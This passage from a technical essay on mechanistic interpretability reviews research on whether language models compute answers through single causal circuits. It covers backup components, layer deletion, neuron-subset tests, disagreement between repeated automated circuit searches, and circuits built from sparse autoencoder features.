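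Other work suggests that opposition is common in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream during ordinary text processing. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. Each layer also adjusted the strength of its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output, so removing a layer from these models would also remove some of the correction that usually follows it. This doesn't explain every case, because GPT-2 lacks this pattern between neighbouring layers but still compensates when parts are removed.

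There is also evidence that relieved opposition explains only part of the repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studies the removal of retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text. After ten of these heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, it attributes 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair to components other than the removed heads and the known suppressing heads. These components include all the other heads and MLPs, so some of the 0.51 could still come from neurons that opposed the answer before the removal. The two papers also use different models and tasks, and their disagreement is unresolved.

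Rushing and Nanda suggest a more general explanation for real backups. Many components may improve whatever partial answer is already in the residual stream. If a name still needs copying, the first head that can copy it does so, and later heads then have nothing to add. In support, they found that the backup name movers sometimes copy names in ordinary text and start copying when given the input that the name movers normally receive. However, induction heads and previous token heads do not seem to have backups, so the beginning of the chain may depend on particular heads even though several could perform the last step.

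### Deleting and swapping layers

Experiments on whole layers might seem to rule out ordered steps. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that when layers were deleted one at a time, only the first was crucial, and deleting any other made predictions almost imperceptibly worse. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark both deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones. Without retraining, their models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust.

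These results count against a chain in which every layer performs an indispensable step, but not against one that skips most layers. Even a swap that moves heads in the chain can leave some links intact. For example, swapping layers 8 and 9 of GPT-2 small would place two name movers before two of the four S-inhibition heads. The other two S-inhibition heads, in layer 7, would still come before every name mover, and the name mover in layer 10 would still come after all four S-inhibition heads.

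Average accuracy may also hide failures on particular tasks. Many words in ordinary text are easy to guess from the words just before them, so a model could still predict these accurately after losing the ability to work out who received the drink. Lad and colleagues propose that models work in four broad stages: combining nearby words, building features, turning those features into predictions, and sharpening the predictions. If they are right, the order of layers matters over long stretches of the network but much less between neighbouring layers.

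### A partial circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied similar methods to the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this study as a disappointment for the field. Using multiple-choice questions with options labelled A to D, the team studied only how the model gets from the text of the right answer to its letter, not how it knows which answer is right.

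The model has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers. Forty-five of these components, fewer than 1%, provided 80% of the positive direct contributions to the correct letter. When the team replaced these components' activations with those from a question with a different answer, the model mostly gave that question's letter. This is good evidence that the last stage of the decision has few parts for a model of this size, although each MLP layer contains thousands of neurons that the team did not separate.

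Lieberum and colleagues also found signs that some attention heads work in sequence. "Content gatherer" heads carry information from the text of the correct option to the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads then use this information to attend to the matching letter and copy it to the output. The researchers checked some of these links but describe the complete diagram as a hypothesis. They also found that the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and could not explain why. Later components may have compensated for the change, in which case patching one component at a time would understate its importance.

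The team had more trouble working out what information the correct letter heads use. They could compress the signals that determine where these heads attend to just three dimensions without reducing performance on ordinary questions. They guessed that these dimensions represent an item's position in a list. If so, the compressed signals should work with any labels. But with random letters in place of A to D, they recovered only a third to a half of the loss, and with numbers, the heads hardly seemed to contribute. Researchers can therefore locate the parts of a causal chain without fully understanding what information passes between them.

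### Causes that are each sufficient

Philosophers call an event overdetermined if it has several causes that were each enough to produce it, as when either of two components could produce the model's output on its own. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes this kind of redundancy as ubiquitous in biological and artificial neural networks. If so, finding that a component's removal has no effect is weak evidence that the component was irrelevant.

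The backup name movers look more like a different case, called preemption. If a building has a generator that starts when the mains electricity fails, cutting the mains leaves the lights on, even though the generator was not powering them before. Mueller notes that preemption is easier to detect than overdetermination. Researchers can remove the parts they already know about and see which others become important, as Wang and colleagues did. In overdetermination, two sufficient causes are both active from the start, so researchers have no indication of which sets of parts to remove together.

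McGrath and colleagues ask which part of a model is responsible for an answer if another part would have replaced it, and they suggest looking to formal theories of actual causation. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) discusses a theory that lets an experimenter hold some variables at their actual values while changing others. In the building example, the experimenter keeps the generator off and cuts the mains. The lights go out, so the mains was the cause of their being on.

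Gong and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2 small. They removed the name movers while keeping the outputs of the backups they had found fixed at their values in the intact model, and the margin fell sharply. By this standard, the name movers were causes of the original answer even though removing them alone has little effect. An explanation of one decision can therefore leave out backups that had no effect on it, but they must be included to explain how the model will behave when damaged.

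A large effect from removing a neuron can also be misleading. If later layers rely on the neuron's constant output, setting that output to zero damages every answer, even though the neuron carries no information about any of them.

### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

Both problems affect demonstrations in which researchers change a model's answer by removing a chosen group of neurons. The interpretability company Goodfire published an example in its 2026 essay *Neural networks are already clean*, and Ömer Tekin Yavuz describes the example in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*. Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. After Goodfire removed a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and gave "Scar" a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

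This shows that the group matters, but not how many of the 18 neurons were necessary or whether other neurons would have worked as well. Yavuz could not run such a large model, so he studied groups of 12 neurons in smaller models. A group of 12 has only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin between the options by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The individual effects of the 12 neurons summed to almost exactly their combined effect, and zeroing the same group also lowered the margin on rephrased and new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons look like a convincing set of separable causes.

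Yet replacing the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions changed the margin by at most 1%, even when those questions had a different correct option. The neurons had nearly the same activations whatever the question, so zero ablation had removed something close to a constant. A comparison with random neurons could not have revealed this. Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried information about any particular city.

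The second study used questions that require an intermediate answer, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" He counted the answer as flipped if the intermediate answer then scored higher than the final one. Replacing the values of randomly chosen neurons never flipped an answer.

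| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flipped an answer | Flipped questions with non-overlapping subsets that each worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

The full group was therefore rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subsets had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. These groups were also much more specific than the one in the first study. They worked on rephrasings of the same question but had little effect on other questions. However, values copied from an unrelated two-step question still lowered the margin by 85% to 92%, so much of the effect may have come from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying "Simba".

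Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with an original margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a margin of 4 or more. This would be expected if the neurons' effects added up. Suppose there are 12 neurons, and copying in the value of any one of them reduces the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and there are many ways to choose two separate groups of five. If the margin is 4, it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap.

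Separate groups of neurons can therefore flip an answer even when it is not overdetermined, because each neuron in the example makes its own measurable difference. Yavuz's measurements are close to this example. A roughly additive formula explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons interacted noticeably. This is evidence that the selected neurons have separable effects, but it counts against identifying any one small subset as the cause of the change.

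Yavuz worked alone and used at most 11 questions per model, so these are pilot results. He picked the 12 neurons partly because they had large individual effects, so he probably missed neurons that matter only in combination. He also intervened only at the last token, where earlier steps of a chain may already be complete. The cut-off of 4 is exploratory because he chose it after seeing the results for Qwen. The questions with small margins may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to confidence.

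## Searching for the same circuit more than once

Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons because he had already chosen which 12 to study. Researchers looking for the mechanism behind a task usually have to search the entire model. If the task has only one mechanism, repeated searches should find it each time, even if they start from different random settings or use different example sentences. If the searches return different circuits that work equally well, it may be impossible to identify which parts are responsible.

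### How programs find circuits

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit for indirect object identification by hand, one group of heads at a time. Automated methods start from the complete graph, in which every component receives an edge from every earlier one, and a program selects which edges to keep. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges if we count each head's queries and keys (which determine where it attends) and values (which determine what it copies) as separate inputs.

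ACDC, the method introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, works backwards from the output. It removes one edge at a time and restores it only if the removal changed the model's output by more than a chosen threshold. This is slow because each test requires running the model again.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster because it uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the edges at once:

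estimated effect = (activation on the altered prompt − activation on the original) × gradient of the margin

If an activation differs by 3 between the prompts and the margin rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation, the estimated effect is 0.6. The estimate is poor when the margin doesn't change linearly with the activation, so a variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

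Other methods, such as Edge Pruning and DiscoGP, learn a mask, which is a set of on-off switches for the edges. Each edge gets an adjustable number that sets how likely the program is to keep it. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to get the right answers with as few edges as possible, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

Researchers usually compare two circuits by their intersection over union, also called the Jaccard index:

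overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit

The score ranges from 0 for circuits with no common edges to 1 for identical circuits. It can look low even when the agreement is well above chance. Two DiscoGP searches on GPT-2 small found circuits of 897 and 971 edges with 292 in common, an overlap of 18.5%. Random circuits of those sizes would overlap by about 1.5%.

### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

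Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately looked for circuits that differ as much as possible. They ran DiscoGP on GPT-2 small, then searched again with a penalty on the edges it had already used:

penalty = λ × (1/|E|) × Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e already used

Here |E| is the number of edges in the model, lₑ is the adjustable number for edge e, σ(lₑ) is roughly the probability of keeping that edge, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search also favours small circuits, and circuits whose removal makes the rest of the model fail. It sets every edge outside the circuit to zero, so the circuit has to work by itself. Chen and colleagues call a circuit that can do this a sheaf.

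Two circuits for indirect object identification, A and B, both ranked the correct name above the wrong one on every test sentence. A had 1,158 edges and B had 1,289, but they shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other sets of prompts, including ones about matching nouns with pronouns and completing Python documentation, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%, and every circuit was over 91% accurate. Without the penalty, the overlaps were between 18.5% and 26.4%.

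The two circuits share about twice as many edges as random circuits of the same sizes, which would share about 46, even though the search was penalised for reusing edges. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the overlap of 4.1% as close to chance. The circuits overlap more in components than in edges. Each uses around 70% of the model's components, and the overlap in components is 64%, compared with about 54% for random selection. The circuits therefore differ mostly in how their components are connected. The component counts also complicate the claim that the circuits are sparse, because a circuit with under 4% of the edges can still run through most of the model.

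These results are strong evidence against the assumption that a circuit is *the* mechanism for a task merely because it is small and accurate. Chen and colleagues also argue that the circuits are alternative mechanisms that are all active when the model runs normally, unlike the backup heads that become active after damage. Their own figures give some reason to doubt this. When they removed circuit A and left the rest of the model intact, accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. The rest of the model still contained 1,193 of the 1,289 edges in circuit B, so B should have kept working if it were an independent route to the answer.

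Perhaps both circuits depend on the 96 edges they share. Or B may work only when everything around it is switched off, and the damaged remainder of the model could have overwhelmed its signal. Under either explanation, A and B are not independent backups for each other.

### What twenty circuits share

Chen and colleagues next ran the penalised search 20 times. The circuits had 929 edges on average and were 99.6% accurate, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20. They conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core.

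Requiring an edge to appear in every circuit is a strict test, though. If each search has a 90% chance of finding an edge, that edge has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20 circuits (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all 20, and together they would cover about 14,300 edges. The actual circuits covered 7,382, so the searches repeatedly selected edges from the same part of the model.

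With every edge except the 11 shared ones set to zero, the model chose the right name more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues then looked for the smallest subset that still worked and found one with three edges, which was 86.7% accurate. The three edges form a single path. The input feeds the first MLP layer (MLP 0), MLP 0 supplies the values for attention head 7 in layer 10, and that head writes to the output.

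They tested whether the full model needs these three edges by removing them in every combination.

| Removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100.0% |
| Any one of the three edges | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the single removals that none of the three edges is indispensable. But removing any two makes the model choose the wrong name more than two-thirds of the time. The three single removals lower accuracy by a total of 0.4 percentage points, while removing all three edges together lowers it by 68.8. We would expect this pattern if the edges were redundant, with the model able to do without any one of them but needing at least two.

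The reason is unclear. Accuracy is a threshold measure, so each single removal could have lowered the margin considerably without changing many answers. But if the losses simply added up, removing the third edge should have lowered accuracy further, and it made almost no difference. The harm from a second removal is also surprising, because the three edges form one path and cutting any of them already blocks it. The damage must involve other routes through the model. Measuring the margin after each removal would make the table much easier to interpret.

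When Chen and colleagues removed the three edges from the circuits they had found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. They also ran new searches that could not use any of the three. For the task as a whole, these searches found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. But when they split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names, the search found small, accurate circuits for each group. They take this as evidence that the three edges seem essential only when we treat indirect object identification as a single task.

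However, splitting the task makes it much easier. The correct answer is always the first name in one group and always the second in the other, so a circuit for either group could output the name in a fixed position without detecting which name is repeated. Only the mixed task requires distinguishing who gave the drink from who received it, and the search could not find a circuit that did this without the three edges.

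### Counting the possible circuits

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for why a model should have many circuits for the same task. The situation resembles the subset-sum problem, in which different selections from a list of numbers can add up to the same total.

1. Assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the output on each prompt. A circuit's effect is then the sum of its edges' contributions.
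2. Round each total to the nearest multiple of a small number δ. For circuits with s edges, each contributing at most B, there are at most (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ possible results, where D is the number of outputs to match across all the prompts.
3. Count the circuits with s edges. If there are more circuits than possible results, at least two circuits must have the same rounded result.
4. If there are enough circuits for each result, two of them must also have few edges in common.
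5. If the model's margin on every prompt is large compared with the remaining errors, small differences in output will not change its answers.

There are more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ ways to choose a circuit of 1,000 edges out of 32,500, but the number of possible results also grows exponentially with the number of prompts in the test. If we want two such circuits with an overlap of at most 4.1%, and we divide the output on each prompt into only ten bins, the condition in step 4 fails after about 13 prompts. The proof therefore cannot guarantee that pairs like A and B exist for a test set of realistic size, although they may exist anyway.

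The counting argument shows only that the two circuits agree with each other, not that they agree with the model, so both could give the same wrong answers. The proof separately assumes that a pruned model's output stays close to the full model's, which is most of what we wanted to know. The assumption that edges contribute independently is also hard to reconcile with the removal experiment, where the effect of one edge depended heavily on whether another was present.

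The argument is still useful as an intuition. If many small contributions add up to an answer and the test only checks which of two names scores higher, many combinations of those contributions will probably pass. But the same reasoning would apply to almost any large network, whether or not it had learned a single mechanism for the task.

### Whether learned masks discover mechanisms or create them

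Gradient descent trains a learned mask by adjusting 32,500 switches until the remaining connections give the right answers. Those connections don't have to do what they do in the full model, so the search could assemble a new solution from existing parts.

The three-edge circuit may be an example. Wang and colleagues had already identified head 7 in layer 10 as a "negative" name mover, which lowers the score of whatever name it attends to. In the full model it attends mainly to "Mary", the correct answer. In the three-edge circuit, the head receives values but no queries or keys, so it should weight all the words equally. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower John's score about twice as much, and "Mary" would win. If this is right, the circuit gets the answer from how often each name appears, using a head that normally lowers the correct answer's score. One test would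 be to add extra mentions of "Mary", which should make the circuit fail.

Chen and colleagues' comparisons between methods also suggest that circuits vary more when the search is less constrained. All the results below are for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small.

| Method | Edges outside the circuit | What the circuit must match | Average edges | Edges in every run | Edges in any run |
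|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | resampled | the model's full output | 353 | 174 | 608 |
| ACDC | set to zero | the model's full output | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 |
| Edge Pruning | resampled | the model's full output | 499 | 226 | 787 |
| Edge Pruning | resampled | the right name | 320 | 35 | 644 |
| DiscoGP | set to zero | the right name | 987 | 20 | 6,560 |
| DiscoGP with penalty | set to zero | the right name | 929 | 11 | 7,382 |

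The methods differ in too many ways to compare directly, but we can compare rows for the same method. Edge Pruning's circuits shared almost half their edges when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every word. When they only had to choose the right name, the shared portion fell to about a tenth. For ACDC, it fell from about half to a seventh when edges outside the circuit were set to zero instead of resampled.

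Chen and colleagues interpret the Edge Pruning result differently. They think matching the full output forces the search to keep edges unrelated to the task, which makes the circuits look more stable than they are. This is plausible, since the full output includes the model's probabilities for thousands of irrelevant words. But a circuit that only has to choose between two names can also use methods that the model doesn't. We cannot tell from the experiment how much each explanation contributes.

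Learning masks for a model with random weights would be an informative control. If the search found small, accurate circuits there too, its success in a trained model would be weak evidence about what training had produced. Sutter and colleagues ran a similar control for alignment maps and found that sufficiently flexible maps could fit an algorithm to an untrained model perfectly. The results in the table come from a trained model, so they don't rule out that the search would also succeed in an untrained one. ACDC is less vulnerable to this problem because it only removes edges that have little effect and does not train anything to solve the task.

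### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Alireza Bayat Makou and colleagues, also finds that repeated searches return different circuits, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about the model. (Jingcheng Niu worked on both papers.) The researchers used ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again. The model then had to copy the target word.

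Every search used the same task, with words drawn from one of four bands, grouped by how common they were in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. Three searches per model in each of the five conditions gave 75 circuits. Each circuit recovered most of its model's accuracy and did better than 100 random circuits of the same size. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and left at most one correct answer out of 225 in the other six.

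Searches within the same band often found different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches for a band. The circuits had at first seemed to be specialised, because those from the same band had slightly more edges in common than those from different bands, and in the four larger models, circuits for rare words were bigger than circuits for common ones.

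These differences had little effect on what the circuits could do. A circuit from one search was about as accurate on another search's examples from the same band as on its own. Makou and colleagues then took the edges shared by all five conditions and added those found for only one band. The added edges improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on that band, which suggests they were not specialised for it. Adding the same number of random edges made almost no difference.

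The edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy in the largest model. But the edges found in at least three of the five closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Counting only the edges that appear every time can therefore be misleading. If the model can pass information along several similar connections and the search keeps whichever one it happens to test last, none of those connections will appear in every circuit.

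The core also resembles a known mechanism, in which induction heads use the output of previous token heads to find the earlier copy of a phrase and repeat what followed. In Pythia-1b, every head that Makou and colleagues classified as an induction head was in the core shared by all conditions. The edges that varied were mostly marginal. By a separate measure of importance, edges found for only one band were usually close to or below the cut-off for a circuit of that size.

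To check whether the transfer tests had missed real specialisation, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue word, the model had to copy from the prompt. After another, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, removing most of the attention heads disrupted only the copying, and removing the corresponding MLP layers disrupted only the memorised rule. This confirmed that these six models used separate mechanisms for the two rules.

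| Comparison in the six models | Overlap | Result of the transfer test |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits for the same rule | 0.79 | kept 99.9% of their accuracy on new examples |
| Circuits for different rules | 0.21 | edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other |

The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are clearly different. This makes the negative result for word frequency more convincing, although a small model built around two rules is an easier case than a pretrained model whose mechanisms partly overlap.

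Another of their tests is less informative. They copied the residual stream at the last word from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another, and in models with more than 70 million parameters, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time. But this worked best in layers near the end of the network, where the state may contain little except the answer. If so, copying it would work regardless of how the model arrived at that answer.

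In a smaller replication with subject-verb agreement, the circuits again had different edges but performed similarly. The edges found in at least three of the five conditions also recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy, as before.

### Comparing the two results

Differences in ablation method explain part of the disagreement. Makou and colleagues replaced the values of edges outside a circuit with values from an altered prompt, so the rest of the model still provided its normal background activity and the circuit only had to supply what distinguished the two prompts. When they set those edges to zero instead, the same circuits' performance fell almost to chance in the larger models. DiscoGP's circuits have to supply everything themselves, including any constant background signals that later components need. There may be many ways to produce these signals, even if only one part of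 the model identifies the answer.

The search method matters too. Makou and colleagues ran ACDC normally, while Chen and colleagues trained masks to avoid edges they had already used, an approach more likely to find unusual circuits. Makou and colleagues did not test learned masks, but they call doing so an important next step. A search that penalised their shared core might therefore find circuits without it.

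The two papers also mean different things by "the same function". Makou and colleagues showed that the circuits succeed on each other's inputs, but the circuits could still compute the answer in different ways. For example, a circuit that counts names and one that inhibits the repeated name could both pass this transfer test. The core that most of the circuits share is stronger evidence for the conclusion that there is one mechanism than the fact that they give the same answers.

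Makou and colleagues say their results support two explanations for the variation: noise in the search, and several small circuits that are equally good. They say the results do not establish that the model has several independent pathways, and they think settling this would require targeted removal of several circuits. Chen and colleagues came close to such a test when they removed circuit A, and their result counts against independence.

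Researchers should test the exact edges they report. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge from any component in the circuit. In Makou and colleagues' experiments, this raised the accuracy of the core shared by all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points. A circuit can therefore appear complete because the test restored most of the edges that the search left out.

### Noise in the search

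Some disagreement between searches could come from having too few examples. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, which would change somewhat if the sample contained different examples. More data can reduce this variation, but it can't settle which explanation is right when several fit all the data, as Méloux's team found in the XOR networks after testing every possible input.

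They first measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean, so the same edge could matter a lot for one prompt and much less for another. EAP's gradient estimates were noisier still, with a standard deviation often larger than the mean.

They then tested how much this affected the final circuits. They created 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, with some appearing more than once, and ran EAP-IG on each. The circuits had an average overlap of 0.56 across three models and three tasks. The overlap was 0.79 with newly generated examples and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts, though the paraphrase figure leaves out one task.

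Changing the settings had a larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues varied how they estimated effects, combined them across prompts, and replaced activations. On a task that requires choosing a year later than a given one, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges, although both matched the model's answer about 80% of the time.

Their results for indirect object identification in the same model look just as unstable but are weaker evidence. Those circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. If none of the circuits explains the task, the differences between them reveal little about whether the task has one mechanism.

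Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. When Makou and colleagues repeated searches within a band, the average overlap was below 0.8 in all five models, ranging from 0.39 to 0.79, yet the circuits did the same job. Overlap gives every edge equal weight, so it can be low even when the important edges are always present. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core.

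The variation between prompts might also be real. Makou and colleagues describe work by Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced indirect object identification one prompt at a time and found that the circuits fell into families according to how the sentence was worded. The same name mover head could also receive quite different internal signals in different templates. A circuit for the whole task may then be an average of several mechanisms, each handling some of the sentences. This would count against a single account of the task, but every decision could still have its own short causal chain.

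### Circuits that recur but are not specific

Finding the same parts every time is not enough either, because those parts might be important for everything the model does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested both properties on six tasks, including addition, logic problems and school science questions, in five models with two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples, they selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated effects. The circuit for a task consisted of the components selected in at least half of the examples.

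When the components were attention heads and whole MLP layers, the circuits were very consistent. With EAP-IG, a median of 89% of each example's components belonged to the task's circuit. But these circuits were not specific to their tasks. On average, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With relevance patching, a different method of estimating effects, the difference was only 5.4 points.

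The circuits for different tasks looked alike, apparently because they were largely made of the same MLP layers. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP layers, so a circuit made of the top 10% has 23 components. In the Gemma models, over 93% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP layers. Any two circuits that include most of the same 26 layers will look alike, whatever the tasks. But each layer contains thousands of neurons, which could be doing different things for different tasks.

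Li and Subramani therefore repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons and found the reverse. Removing a task's own neurons damaged that task far more than removing another task's neurons. But a median of only 4% of each example's neurons belonged to the circuit for the task. Removing the few that did recur reduced accuracy much more than removing random neurons from outside the circuit, by about half of the model's original accuracy on average.

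These results help explain why researchers can disagree about whether a task has a single mechanism. Almost every example uses the same layers, but so does almost every task. Among neurons, a small set recurs across examples, while a much larger set changes from one example to the next. A researcher could describe this either as a core with variable details or as many different circuits.

Circuits that are found consistently aren't necessarily important, either. For the logic problems, the circuits of heads and layers were highly consistent, but removing them did only slightly more damage than removing random components. The choice of method also affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and relevance patching produced circuits for the same task with an average overlap of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. A researcher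 who ran only one of these methods many times could mistake a pattern produced by the method for a stable property of the model.

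## Circuits built from sparse features and from neurons

When Li and Subramani built circuits from attention heads and whole MLP layers, the circuits for different tasks were nearly the same, whereas individual neurons were specific to each task. Researchers who believe in causal chains generally explain results like this by arguing that a component that does many unrelated jobs will turn up in every circuit and make each one look larger and more tangled than it is. If so, some of the evidence for distributed computation might come from dividing the network into the wrong parts.

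### Sparse autoencoders

If networks store features as directions in their activations, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, those directions should be better circuit components than attention heads or neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network meant to recover these directions without labels. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model.

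1. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations, f = ReLU(W_E(x − b) + c). W_E is a matrix, b and c are constant vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features can be completely inactive.
2. The decoder gives each feature i a direction vᵢ of length 1 and adds the directions up in proportion to the activations, x̂ = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b.
3. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise a loss with two terms:

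loss = ‖x̂ − x‖ + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions can reproduce x with activations of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. The third can reproduce x alone with an activation of 5, for a penalty of 5λ, so training favours using the third feature alone.

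Each SAE had 32,768 features for an activation vector of 512 numbers, or 64 features per number. Marks and colleagues trained one SAE for the embedding and three for each layer, on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Together, these 19 SAEs had about nine times as many weights as the model. But few features were active at once, on average 54 to 108 in the residual stream, depending on the layer.

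The reconstructions captured 83% to 99% of the variance in the activations, but the missing part can still matter a lot. Replacing the residual stream near the end of the model with its reconstruction raised the loss by 0.55 nats, which is equivalent to multiplying the probability of the correct next word by about 0.58.

### From features to circuits

Marks and colleagues then treated each feature, at each word of the prompt, as a node in the model's computation. They also made an error node for whatever the SAE failed to reproduce. An activation is exactly the sum of its reconstruction and its error, so adding these nodes does not change how the model runs.

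Patching hundreds of thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so they estimated the effects with gradients, as edge attribution patching does. They averaged the gradient over ten points between the prompts, because a single gradient underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. For a connection from feature u to a later feature d, the estimate multiplies two gradients:

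edge effect = (change in u) × (change in d per unit of u) × (change in margin per unit of d)

If each unit of feature u raises feature d by 0.5, and each unit of d raises the margin by 0.3, then a rise of 2 in u gives the edge from u to d an effect of 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. When both features are in the residual stream, the calculation subtracts any effect that passes through attention or MLP features between them, so that no path counts twice. The circuit consists of the nodes and edges whose effects exceed chosen thresholds.

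### Choosing singular and plural verbs

The main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder prompts put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the correct next verb is "does" even though "managers" is plural. Each prompt had a counterpart that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural.

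On average, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance under mean ablation, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Ablating a few nodes eliminated the performance, while doing the same with neurons required ablating hundreds. The faithfulness figures exclude the first two layers, where components tend to respond to particular words and may not carry over to new sentences. People also found the features easier to interpret. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave the top features for one type of agreement an average score of 62 and the top neurons 30.

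The error nodes make this comparison less fair than it looks, because each counts as a single node but can carry anything the dictionary missed, in all 512 dimensions. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes from the residual stream, the circuits performed much worse and could no longer approach the full model's performance at any size. Removing only the attention and MLP error nodes did less damage. But ablating a few features eliminated the behaviour even with every error node left in place. The features were therefore necessary, but they could not reproduce the behaviour without the uninterpreted parts of the activations.

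Similarly, the circuits that score well differ from the ones people can read. For sentences like the one about the athlete, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until the circuit was small enough to label by hand. It had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundaries of the clause "that the managers like" and help move information about the subject's number to the end of it. These are plausible ordered steps, but the circuit accounts for only about a fifth of the behaviour.

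The circuit for a related construction, as in "The secretaries near the cars", shared over 85% of its features with this one, which suggests that the model handles both kinds of interruption in much the same way.

A circuit can also contain more than one chain. Marks and colleagues automatically grouped passages of ordinary text by the model's internal activity, then found a circuit for each group. In one group, the next word was always "to". The circuit had one mechanism for words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and another for objects, as in "They asked us to". The two mechanisms both influenced the output without fully merging. Counting the nodes in the whole circuit would therefore overstate how many are involved in completing one sentence.

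### Removing features from a classifier

If features are separable causes, removing some of them should change one aspect of a decision without affecting the others. Marks and colleagues tested this on a classifier that identifies a person's profession from a short biography. They trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could do well by detecting either profession or gender. They found a circuit of 67 features for its decisions, inspected each by hand, and ablated the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession, many of which responded to gendered names and pronouns.

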